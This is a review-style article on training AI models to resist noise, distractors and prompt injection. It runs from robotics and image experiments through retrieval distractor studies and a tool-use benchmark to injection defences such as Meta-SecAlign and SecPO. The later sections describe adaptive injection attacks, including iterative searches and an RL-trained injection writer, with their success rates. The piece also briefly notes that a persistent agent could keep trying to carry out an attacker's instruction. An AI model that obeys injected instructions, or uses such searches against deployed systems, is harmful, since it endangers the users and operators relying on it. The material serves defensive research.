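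Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, came closer to that comparison, though entirely in simulation. They evolved jumping and walking robots while adding random errors to every movement command. Earlier work had used errors with a variance of 0.01. Under one of their two scoring systems, controllers evolved at 0.3 did better than those evolved at 0.01, even in tests at 0.01. This scoring system gave a bonus for not falling over, and with little noise many robots learned to stand still and collect it. Heavy noise made evolution less likely to get stuck on that strategy. Raising the noise gradually, which is roughly what OpenAI's automatic method does, had no advantage over keeping it constant.

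The robots were far less tolerant of variation in their starting posture. A simulated humanoid usually learned to walk when the variation in its joint angles was 0.03 radians (about 2 degrees), but failed when it was 0.1 (about 6 degrees). At the higher setting, scoring the same population twice gave two almost unrelated rankings, so evolution had very little basis for selection. Carvalho and Nolfi think the robots tolerated errors in movement better because they could correct them as they went.

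### Hard cases in a wide range

Widening a training range can also fill it with cases too easy to learn from. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, showed this with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength is normally 13. A controller trained on strengths drawn evenly from 8 to 20 still failed to land well with weak engines. One trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range. Every controller they tested could land with strengths above 12, so about two-thirds of the range from 8 to 20 was easy practice.

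In other tasks, uniform sampling made the results erratic. A simulated arm learned to push a puck under difficult conditions, then partly lost that ability as training continued. In a reaching task, repeated training runs ended with very different levels of skill. Mehta and colleagues blame the constant random mixing of easy and hard cases, which lets a controller learn good behavior and then lose it.

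Their alternative is a second program that proposes settings for the simulation. It earns a reward when the controller behaves differently than in the normal simulation, which usually means the settings are difficult. Once the controller has mastered those settings, the program proposes different ones. The team tried the method on two tasks with real robot arms, testing five controllers per method on 25 goals each in every condition. The new method matched or beat uniform sampling, and its results were more consistent.

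This method lies between random variation and worst-case training, because an engineer still sets the ranges but a search selects what to practise within them. It also makes excessive ranges more dangerous. The team first allowed engine strengths down to 6, but below about 8 the lander nearly always hits the ground too fast, whatever the controller does. Uniform sampling would have drawn these hopeless cases a seventh of the time. The search kept returning to them because they were difficult, and the resulting controllers were useless. A search for harder and harder distractors could fail in the same way if it produced contexts in which the question no longer has a clear answer.

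### A single strong dose for images

Exaggerated noise worked well in an experiment on photographs. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on ordinary random noise of different strengths, leaving half of each batch clean. The best strength was about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is stronger than any noise in their test benchmark of natural defects, where the maximum is 0.38.

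| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on blur, weather and digital defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 42.3% |
| Five noise strengths, from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 45.2% |
| One noise strength, 0.5 | 75.9% | 47.1% |

The right-hand column leaves out the noisy images, so it shows how well the training carried over to other defects. Rusak and colleagues conclude that mixing strengths is unnecessary and can even be harmful. But the mixture was weaker as well as more varied, with an average strength of only about 0.2, and either difference could explain its lower score.

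Training noise can also be too strong. Rusak and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which found that noise training didn't help with other defects, used far stronger noise than they did.

The well-chosen amount of noise helped less against deliberate attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel by about a quarter of one brightness level, the ordinary network classified 18.1% of images correctly, the noise-trained network 28.1% and an adversarially trained one 58.5%.

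### Disturbing a model that uses tools

The closest test on language models is *AgentRobustBench*, whose designers took the idea of domain randomization directly from robotics. In each task, a model receives a request and a list of software tools, and must call the right tool with the right inputs. The team started with 199 tasks and disturbed them in 22 ways, based on bug reports or published studies. The disturbances fall into four groups:

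- Changes of wording, such as typos in the request or a reworded description of a tool.
- Extra tools, such as a second tool with the same name as the right one but the wrong inputs.
- Misleading information about tools. For example, the user asks for a cheap option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name costs more than the right one, according to its description.
- Runtime errors, such as a timeout. The model's first call fails, and it has to try again.

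The team tested 21 models. Changes of wording lowered each model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading information lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average, and runtime errors by about 30.

Some of the misleading cases are debatable. In one, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The benchmark adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" and counts it as the right choice, so a model that calls the existing tool "country_info.capital" gets no credit. Only the new tool's description could give the model a reason to prefer it.

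### Half a dose or a full one

To see whether training could help, the team used reinforcement learning on a model with three billion parameters, rewarding it for choosing the right tool and inputs. They compared three versions of the model. The first, which was already public, was trained on 4,000 clean examples. The second was trained on 4,000 examples, half of them disturbed, and the third on about 3,900 examples, all disturbed. The team drew the disturbances evenly from the 16 types in the first three groups and left out runtime errors to see whether the training would carry over to them.

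| | Clean training | Half disturbed | All disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on disturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| Points lost to changes of wording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Points lost to extra tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Points lost to misleading information | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Points lost to runtime errors | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

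The figures don't support the team's claim of a dose response for wording and misleading information, in which more disturbance in training led to smaller losses in testing. For changes of wording, the half-disturbed model lost the most of the three. For misleading information, the losses fall in the expected order, but each has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the half-disturbed and fully disturbed models are only 3.3 points apart. The fully disturbed model solved about 12 more of the 696 tasks in that group than the half-disturbed model did.

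Accuracy over all disturbed tasks was nearly the same for the two models, so the first half of the dose seems to have brought nearly all the benefit. A direct statistical comparison of the two on the same tasks might find a small difference, but the team reports such comparisons only with the clean-trained model. The margins of error account only for the choice of test tasks, and each mixture had a single training run, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

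The kind of disturbance mattered more than the number of distinct examples. The team trained two further models on 1,881 distinct disturbed examples each, repeated to fill a set of the usual size. The model whose examples included misleading information about tools got 30.3% of tasks with such information right. The fully disturbed model, which had about twice as many distinct examples, got 31.2%. The model whose examples included only wording changes and extra tools got 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the model trained on clean examples.

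### Trying again after an error

None of the training data contained runtime errors, yet disturbed training reduced the loss they caused from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or about 27%. The team thinks this is because the model became more persistent. After an error, a model can call a tool again or give up, for instance by telling the user to try later. In 1,194 tests, the clean-trained model failed 808 times and gave up in 380 of those cases. The fully disturbed model failed 702 times and gave up in about 240. It made about 34 more wrong calls than the clean-trained model, but enough of its extra attempts succeeded to outweigh them.

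Part of this gain comes from avoiding the harm done by clean training. The original model, before any training on tools, passed 37.1% of the runtime-error tests. Clean training lowered this to 32.3%, while fully disturbed training raised it to 41.2%. Fully disturbed training therefore beat clean training by about 9 points but improved on the original model by only about 4. The half-disturbed model did slightly better, at 42.6%.

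Persistence also helps less when the error keeps happening. In a test where a timeout could recur up to three times, the recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

Training with disturbances did not help models handle extra tools. The team suspects that small models lack the capacity to do so, and larger models did tend to lose slightly less accuracy when given extra tools. Larger size did not reliably help with misleading information or runtime errors. In the Qwen3 family, runtime errors lowered accuracy by 29.3 points in the model with 8 billion parameters and by 37.7 points in the one with 32 billion. Larger models have more accuracy to lose because they do better on clean tasks, but both models still scored about the same with runtime errors, at about 38%. Across all disturbances, the larger model scored 52.4% and the smaller one 44.8%.

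After disturbed training, the three-billion-parameter model came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, which scored 47.0% on the disturbed tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 50.2%. The team didn't try the training on larger models, so whether it would help stronger ones is unknown.

Fixed rules or a language model produced all of these disturbances, and no attacker searched for them, so they are noise, even though the paper calls the training inputs adversarial. The team leaves prompt injection in tool output to a future version of the benchmark. Persistence might even hurt there, since an agent that accepts an attacker's instruction could keep trying until it carries it out.

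### More clutter in the context

Studies that add irrelevant text to training have had mixed results. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) uses artificial arithmetic problems built from networks of linked quantities. The researchers can increase the distraction without changing the answer by adding quantities the solution doesn't need. Models trained with strong distraction did best across various levels of it, including on problems outside the range used in training. This is the most direct support for this approach, although unneeded quantities are very different from adversarial attacks.

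*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that replacing the least relevant retrieved documents with random ones during training didn't necessarily make a model more robust in new subject areas. One possible reason is that the swap made the task easier, since a random document is easier to dismiss than even the least relevant search result, which usually has something to do with the question.

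A language model could plausibly resemble the robot that needed doubled noise to reach its lamp. Suppose every training context contains one passage about Pink Floyd and thirty about unrelated subjects. The model can do well by finding the only passage on the right subject and trusting it. This shortcut fails when two passages discuss the band and one gives the wrong album. Adding more unrelated passages wouldn't make the model rely on the shortcut less, but varying how many passages share the question's subject might.

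## Does training on one kind of distractor protect against others?

A model can do well on its training data by learning to trust the only passage on the right subject, but this strategy may fail when the distractors change. Researchers found this problem in 2017 in question-answering programs much smaller than today's language models.

### One misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph, using a method called AddSent:

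1. A program changes key words in the question so that it asks about something else. A question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII becomes one about number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. The program picks a false answer of the right type, such as the name Jeff Dean.
3. It combines the two into a statement that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar.

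The new sentence doesn't contradict the paragraph, so the right answer stays the same, but the average F1 score of sixteen published programs fell from 75 to 36. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the right one.

Jia and Liang then trained one program on paragraphs with added sentences, leaving out the crowd workers to save money. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant that put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers.

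| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with added sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence at the start, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the model's score by about 36 points on the kind of distractor it was trained on, but by only 5 on a variant. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and reject names like Jeff Dean.

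In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), Wang and Bansal attributed this failure to superficial clues in the added sentences and a lack of ordinary paragraphs in which the same clues would have been misleading. To fix this, they varied the added sentence's position and the false answers, much as Jakobi varied everything that a robot's controller shouldn't rely on. Combined with changes to the model itself, this raised a leading model's AddSent score by 36.46%. The model still had trouble with some distractors, such as those that replaced a word with its opposite.

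Training on worst cases doesn't solve the problem if they involve the wrong kind of change. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes models trained against small changes to word vectors, chosen to cause errors. The best model also did best on AddSent, but mainly because it was better at answering questions in general. It gained little extra resistance to AddSent's misleading sentences.

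### Mixing useful and useless passages

Retrieval-augmented generation made the problem more important, because a search step can supply a misleading passage by accident. For example, Llama 2 13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it answered without retrieval. It answered incorrectly when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who had played a different character, Cooper Barrett.

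In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a language model on five sets of questions. Adding a randomly chosen passage lowered its accuracy on all five, and even Google's top result lowered it on two. To try to fix this, they fine-tuned the model on questions paired with the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average) or the top result for a different question, all with equal probability. This mixture was meant to teach the model to use retrieved text when it helped and ignore it when it didn't.

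The training used about 1,000 questions for the simplest question set and 400 to 500 for each of two harder ones, and took a few hours of computing. Retrieval then helped on all three sets, including one where it had previously reduced accuracy. Given random passages, the model did about as well as one fine-tuned without retrieval. The team also tried having a second model check whether the passage supported the answer. If it didn't, the system answered from memory. This filter kept retrieval from reducing accuracy but also threw away useful passages.

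Distractor training can therefore be effective with few resources. But each of the three question sets had its own training data, and the same procedure produced the random passages for both training and testing. These results don't show whether the resistance would extend to other kinds of text.

### Training on the hardest of four contexts

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) made the training respond to the model's weaknesses in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They gave each of 4,500 training questions four possible contexts: a useful passage alone, or the same passage with an irrelevant one, with one on the same topic that lacked the answer, or with one that gave a false answer. At each step, the program calculated the loss on all four and trained mainly on the highest:

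> loss used for training = highest loss + 0.1 × (highest loss − lowest loss)²

The second term discourages the model from becoming good at one kind of context and bad at another. The team also trained the model to identify which kind of context it had received. The method resembles the inner loop of adversarial training, but it searches only four ready-made candidates.

The table shows the percentage of 3,000 test questions for which Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer.

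| Training | Useful passage only | With irrelevant passage | With same-topic passage | With false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Useful passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Mixture from Yoran and colleagues | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four contexts for every question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Hardest of the four contexts | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

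The largest improvement came from training without any distractors. It cut the drop in score caused by an irrelevant passage from about 9 points to 1, probably because the model had learned what the task required. Training on all four contexts improved scores much further, but some of that advantage probably came from extra practice. It used four times as many examples and also raised the score by 6 points when the model saw only useful passages. Choosing the hardest context added another 2.5 points on average.

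The mixture in the third row contained no deliberately false answers, yet training on it raised the score on them from 65.4 to 68.4. Some resistance therefore carried over from other kinds of distractor, but the gain was much smaller than from training on false answers directly.

Those direct gains may be less reliable than they look. To make a false-answer passage, Fang and colleagues took a second passage containing the right answer and replaced the answer with a wrong one. This gave the model two conflicting passages, often with little in the text to show which was right. Yet after training, the false passage lowered its score by only 1 point. The model may have remembered the right answer, or it may have detected signs of the alteration, such as a name that didn't suit the rest of the sentence. In the second case, the model would be repeating the mistake of 2017, and a carefully written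 page placing "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* could still fool it. The test used the same three kinds of distractor as the training, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### New subjects and new kinds of noise

In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues separated the effect of new subjects from the effect of new noise. They fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B on general-knowledge questions, either with the original search results or with random passages replacing the least relevant ones. They then tested it on questions about medicine, technical support and finance.

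The team disrupted retrieval in three ways: replacing four of the five passages with random ones, skipping the step that sorts search results by relevance, and supplying 20 passages instead of 5. For each change, the table gives the model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with ordinary retrieval. A value of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy.

| Training | Random passages | No sorting | 20 passages | Accuracy with ordinary retrieval |
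| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 58% |
| Short answers | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Short answers, with distractors | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Teacher's answers | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, with distractors | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 61% |

Resistance to random passages carried over to the new subjects. With the teacher's answers, for example, distractor training raised the share from 0.83 to 0.94, which corresponds to accuracy rising from about 52% to 57% when most passages were random. The resistance didn't carry over reliably to other disruptions, and in one case the model trained with distractors handled 20 passages worse. Distractor training also slightly lowered accuracy with ordinary retrieval in every group of subjects tested.

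The training answers mattered more than the distractors. Public question sets usually supply a name or a date as the answer. When Misrahi and colleagues trained a model on these sets, its accuracy on questions needing longer answers fell from 52% to 42%. When they instead used answers that a larger model wrote from the same passages, accuracy rose to 61%. They think short answers force a model to abandon its usual way of writing, so much of the training goes into imitating a format. Longer answers also give the model examples of how to use the passages to explain a conclusion.

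### Eleven datasets

*Lost in the Noise* covers a much wider range of tasks. Lee and colleagues used eleven datasets: three on retrieval, three on reasoning, two on software tools and three on alignment, such as tests for social bias. They tested models on 2,766 questions, first without added text and then with a random document, a random chat history or a hard negative. They removed examples in which the added text helped solve the problem.

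All seven models did worse with every kind of added text. The smallest average loss was about 8%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a random document. The largest was 81%, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with a hard negative.

The second figure overstates the damage because the researchers averaged the eleven scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. Much of the drop in the DeepSeek model's average comes from its score on a simulated shop's customer-service tasks, which fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

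The damage also depended heavily on the task. With a hard negative, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 60.5, while its score on a mathematics contest fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. With a random document, the bias score fell only to 90.0 and the mathematics score fell to 81.3. So a model's resistance to one kind of distractor on one task is a poor predictor of its resistance to other distractors or on other tasks.

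### Imitation or reward

To see whether training could help, Lee and colleagues built a training set from other sources and checked that it didn't overlap with the benchmark. It contained the same three kinds of distractor, so the experiment tests transfer to new datasets but not to new kinds of distractor. They compared four approaches:

- Instructions in the prompt on how to find and use the relevant information.
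- Supervised fine-tuning on given answers.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer, as judged by another model.
- Reinforcement learning with a second reward for evidence. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information inside a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge compares this with the correct source.

The table shows average scores with hard negatives.

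| Model | Untrained | Instructions | Supervised | Reward for the answer | Rewards for answer and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. Supervised training had worked well for Yoran and Fang, but they tested their models on the same kind of questions they had trained on. Lee and colleagues tested theirs on tasks ranging from contest mathematics to booking flights, which covered more skills that the models could have lost.

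The training answers may also be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which puts less pressure on the model to change how it usually reasons. If that is the reason, supervised training might do better with answers close to the model's own style, as it did for Misrahi and colleagues. The comparison by Lee and colleagues doesn't settle this, so it's too early to rule out supervised distractor training.

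A model rewarded only for its answer can earn the reward by remembering or guessing the answer, without finding the right passage. The reward for evidence makes this harder, and as training went on, fewer of the model's chains of reasoning went wrong because of a distractor. Rewarding evidence requires training examples in which the developer already knows which text is useful.

Rewarding evidence as well as answers raised Qwen3-4B's average score with hard negatives by nearly 9 points, but little of this came from the retrieval tasks. Its ordinary average on the three retrieval datasets rose only from 26.5 to 29.7, while its score on the mathematics contest rose from 14.4 to 25.5. Lee and colleagues report that the method also improved results on clean inputs, so part of the gain probably reflects better problem-solving rather than better resistance to distractors. The largest of the three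 models improved by less than 3 points.

### Fewer distractors at first

If rewarding a model for citing evidence teaches it to recognise useful text, the training contexts may not need much noise. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, trained a model to answer questions that require several passages and to cite the passages it used. They used a curriculum that varied the amount of noise during training.

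The model learned to cite and reason more efficiently when trained on examples with fewer distractors, and it still performed well as the number of irrelevant passages grew. This is evidence against exaggerating the number of distractors, at least from the start. A model that almost never finds the right passages earns almost no reward, so it has little to learn from.

In the arithmetic experiments in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, by contrast, models trained with strong distraction did best. The difference may arise because a model that already knows how to add can practise ignoring unneeded quantities straight away, while a model that can't yet combine facts from several passages has to learn that first. Neither study tests this explanation.

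### Why attention struggles

A possible reason for these uneven results is how a language model weights the words in its input. In a step called attention, the model scores each earlier word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In tests with simple arithmetic, Lee and colleagues found that a model gave far more weight to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

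Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that attention is poorly suited to judging relevance. They give the example "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" "Exhausted" matters because it describes Bob and the question asks how Bob feels, so judging its relevance takes at least three pieces of information. Attention compares words in pairs, and a network needs several layers to combine the comparisons. Large models have enough layers, at least in theory, but the small models that search for documents may not, which would help explain why irrelevant passages keep reaching the context.

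Their second argument concerns fine-tuning. The weight of a word grows exponentially with its score, and fine-tuning adds an adjustment to that score:

> new weight is proportional to e^(old score + adjustment)

Filtering out noise requires strongly negative adjustments to irrelevant words. The adjustments to useful words must be almost identical to each other to preserve the balance among those words, because a difference of 1 between two of them changes their relative weight by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Ordinary fine-tuning has to do both with a single linear formula, which Liu and colleagues consider structurally unsuited to the job.

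The adjustment therefore passes through a curve that rises steeply near zero and then flattens. With the curve's limit set to 5, adjustments of 2, 3 and 4 become about 4.8, 5.0 and 5.0, while −2 becomes about −4.8. This widens the gap between useful and irrelevant words but keeps nearly the same balance among the useful ones. For very large adjustments, the curve becomes a straight line again, so the model can still favour some useful words over others.

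The modified attention worked only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, the method it was meant to replace. On five question sets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2% without training, 72.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.2% with the modified attention, so ordinary fine-tuning achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement. The mathematical argument mainly concerns a single attention calculation, and the rest of the network may make up for that calculation's limits. The experiment also trained and tested on the same question sets with the same kind of distractor, so it gives no evidence about transfer.

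Misrahi and colleagues found another sign that attention isn't the main obstacle. When they trained on short answers, updating only the parts of the network that control attention worked better on some unfamiliar subjects than updating the whole network. When they trained on the teacher's answers, it hardly mattered which parts they updated.

A simpler change, putting the question before the documents, also helped. It raised accuracy on one question set from 46.7% to 52.4% for the untrained Llama model and from 56.3% to 61.2% for the larger GPT-4o. Each word in a language model's context can draw only on the words before it, so if the question comes last, the model can't use it when processing the documents.

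### Distractors found by search

Average accuracy can make a model look more resistant to distractors than it is. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) points out that the average can hide changes in individual answers when irrelevant text is present. Suppose such text turns five of a hundred answers from right to wrong and another five from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, but an adversary has five cases in which the text makes the model fail.

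Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, looked for such cases automatically. They added text to multiple-choice questions without changing the question or the right answer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the search:

1. For each wrong answer, a language model writes some extra context intended to make that answer tempting.
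2. A check discards any version that changes the meaning of the question or makes it too long.
3. The program puts each remaining version to the target model several times and records r, the share of correct answers.
4. The program picks the most promising version and adds more text to it. With the settings used, a version's value is e^(2/r) divided by the number of rounds so far. A version that the model gets right half the time is therefore worth about seven times as much as one it always gets right.
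5. When the model gets a version wrong every time, the program saves it.

Across seven models, average accuracy was 84.3% on the original questions. It fell to 77.4% when a language model wrote a distraction in a single attempt, and to 32.3% with distractions found by the search. The larger drop is partly due to the search keeping the versions that a model gets wrong, but an attacker would do the same.

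Repeated attempts seem to have mattered more than the method for choosing the next one. The search succeeded against the target on 59% of questions with the full formula and on 53% when the formula ignored r. The distractions also worked on models the search hadn't targeted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when the much smaller Gemma 2 27B had written the distractions.

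Telling models to concentrate on the essential information changed their accuracy by less than 3 points. Preference training worked much better. The team collected about 1,200 pairs of right and wrong answers to distracted questions, trained three small models on some of them and tested on the rest:

| Model | Accuracy on distracted questions before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
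| Gemma 2 2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

After training, Phi-3.5-mini did better than GPT-4o, which scored 56.8%. The team concluded from case studies that the trained models had become better at ignoring irrelevant context and had not simply gained new knowledge.

Training on distractors found by search can help against other distractors found by search. But the training and test questions came from the same search, which had not targeted the trained models. In the humanoid game, retraining also removed the weakness that the first adversary had exploited, but a new adversary soon found another. A fairer test would rerun the whole search against the trained Phi.

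### How far the protection extends

The strongest evidence is for transfer to new datasets. A model trained to ignore random passages in general-knowledge questions also ignored them in medical and financial questions, and reinforcement learning improved results on datasets not used in training. Even these gains were often modest, and some probably came from the models getting better at the task itself.

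Training on one kind of distractor protects less against other kinds. The gain was about 3 points in the comparison by Fang and colleagues and about 5 in the 2017 experiment. More encouragingly, some tool-using models recovered better from errors they had never seen in training, but they seem to have learned to persist rather than to judge relevance.

None of these experiments trained a language model on random distractors and then searched for new ones that fool it, so it remains unproven that such training protects against distractors found by search. Models that lost about 7 points to distractors made in one attempt lost 52 to distractors found by search, which gives little reason for optimism. All of these distractors also work by offering information that competes with the right answer, whereas an injected instruction is meant to change the task.

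## Does the training hold against an attacker who adapts?

Developers train models to resist injected instructions much as they train them to resist distractors, but with simulated attacks instead of irrelevant passages. In 2026, several teams tested whether this training still works when the attacker adapts to the trained model.

### Training on simulated injections

The application puts the user's request in one part of the context and all outside material in another, with reserved markers around each. Software keeps the exact markers out of the outside material, so an attacker can only imitate them. The developer trains the model to take instructions only from the user's part.

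Sizhe Chen led the work on three successive versions of this idea. StruQ used supervised fine-tuning on inputs with and without injections, always with the answer to the user's request as the target. SecAlign added a rejected answer, the one that obeys the injection, and used preference training to push the two apart. Meta-SecAlign, from 2025, varies where the injection appears and uses answers from the model itself. It builds each training example as follows:

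1. Take an ordinary request with some data attached, such as a question and a passage.
2. Pick another request at random from the same collection and insert it at the start or end of the data.
3. Have the undefended model answer the original request without the insertion. This is the preferred answer.
4. Have the undefended model answer the inserted request by itself. This is the rejected answer.
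5. Train the model to favour the preferred answer when it reads the data with the insertion.

The inserted request has the form of an attack, but it is closer to noise than to an adversarial input in that nobody selected it for its ability to fool the model.

The method works well against fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, tested a set of these on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using data similar to the training data. The best attack succeeded 89% of the time against the undefended model, 9% after StruQ and 1.4% after Meta-SecAlign.

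Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on the same model with three adaptive attacks, which succeeded in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases, compared with 1.8% for fixed attacks. Two of the adaptive attacks were searches that tried up to 800 injections per case. One derived new versions from the most successful injections, and the other followed a branching tree of variations. The third, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections that work on the target, then makes ten attempts per case. Adaptive attacks also succeeded in 83% to 99% of cases against six earlier defences of other kinds (filters, detectors and prompting methods) on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

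### What 800 attempts can do

Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that all 800 fail is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. The attacker therefore has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

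| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 800 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 7.7% |

A defence that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 would look excellent in most tests, but an attacker who kept trying would still get through more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues' fixed test used six attacks per case and counted a success if any worked. The 1.8% success rate against Meta-SecAlign is therefore equivalent to about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, at least one of 800 independent attempts would succeed in 91% of cases, close to the 89.1% that the breeding search achieved. Ten independent attempts would succeed in only 3% of cases, yet PISmith succeeded in 95.1% within ten attempts. It had already been trained against the defended model, with roughly 15,000 attempts at other tasks. Repetition alone could explain the breeding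 search's success, but PISmith must have learned which attacks work.

### Searching while the model trains

Chen and colleagues blame Meta-SecAlign's weakness partly on its weak simulated attacks and partly on its loss. Their replacement, SecPO, changes both. It starts from the same random insertions but improves each one against the model in training:

1. A program prepares eight versions of the injection.
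2. The current model answers the input with each version in place.
3. A second language model judges how far each answer followed the injection, scores it from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements.
4. A third language model uses this feedback to write eight new versions, and the cycle repeats until the model has faced 240.
5. The program keeps the version with the highest score and trains the model on it.

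This is the inner and outer loop of adversarial training, but the search for attacks uses language models instead of the gradients used for images. The search needed about 4.6 million answers from the model for the 19,157 training examples. The whole run took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Gong and colleagues estimate that building a gradient search into their training would take about 32,000 processor-hours, against 5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also tried a gradient method that needs less computation because it adjusts the vectors representing words instead of the words themselves. None of its six versions beat plain Meta-SecAlign on fixed attacks, and one cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%.

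By step 30 of about 75, the training search rarely found an injection that worked. Stronger searches still found some in the finished model.

### What the loss compares

Meta-SecAlign's loss depends on how far the model has moved from its undefended version. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives an answer when it reads the injected input, and p₀ for the probability from the undefended model:

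> margin = [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)] − [log p₀(preferred) − log p₀(rejected)]
>
> loss = −log σ(0.1 × margin)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model also receives the injected input. SecPO changes only this part of the formula, giving the undefended model the clean input instead.

Suppose an injection makes the undefended model give the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the preferred one, while on the clean input the preferred answer is ahead by 30. Partway through training, the preferred answer is ahead by 10 on the injected input. Meta-SecAlign compares this with the undefended model's result on the same injected input, so its margin is 10 + 20 = 30 and the loss hardly pushes the model any further. SecPO compares it with the result on the clean input, so its margin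 is 10 − 30 = −20 and the push is about 19 times as strong. Training with SecPO therefore keeps pushing the model until it favours the preferred answer about as strongly as it would have without the injection.

When an injection has little effect on the undefended model, the two margins are nearly equal, and so are the two pushes. SecPO therefore concentrates on the injections that work. Chen and colleagues also prove that their loss leads to an ideal model that is safe and equally useful, but the proof assumes something about the training pairs that they don't show to be true, so the experiments are better evidence for this result.

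### Separating the search from the loss

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column keeps Meta-SecAlign's loss and adds only the searched injections.

| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Searched injections | Searched injections and SecPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Breeding search, at 800 | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
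| Tree search, at 800 | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, at 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Training on searched injections instead of random ones cut the success rates of adaptive attacks by 53 to 72 percentage points. This comparison is the closest equivalent for language models of the 2014 experiment on handwritten digits, where training on random noise gave almost no protection against an attack but training on the attack itself helped a great deal. The test here is harder because the attackers used different methods from the training search and attacked the finished model.

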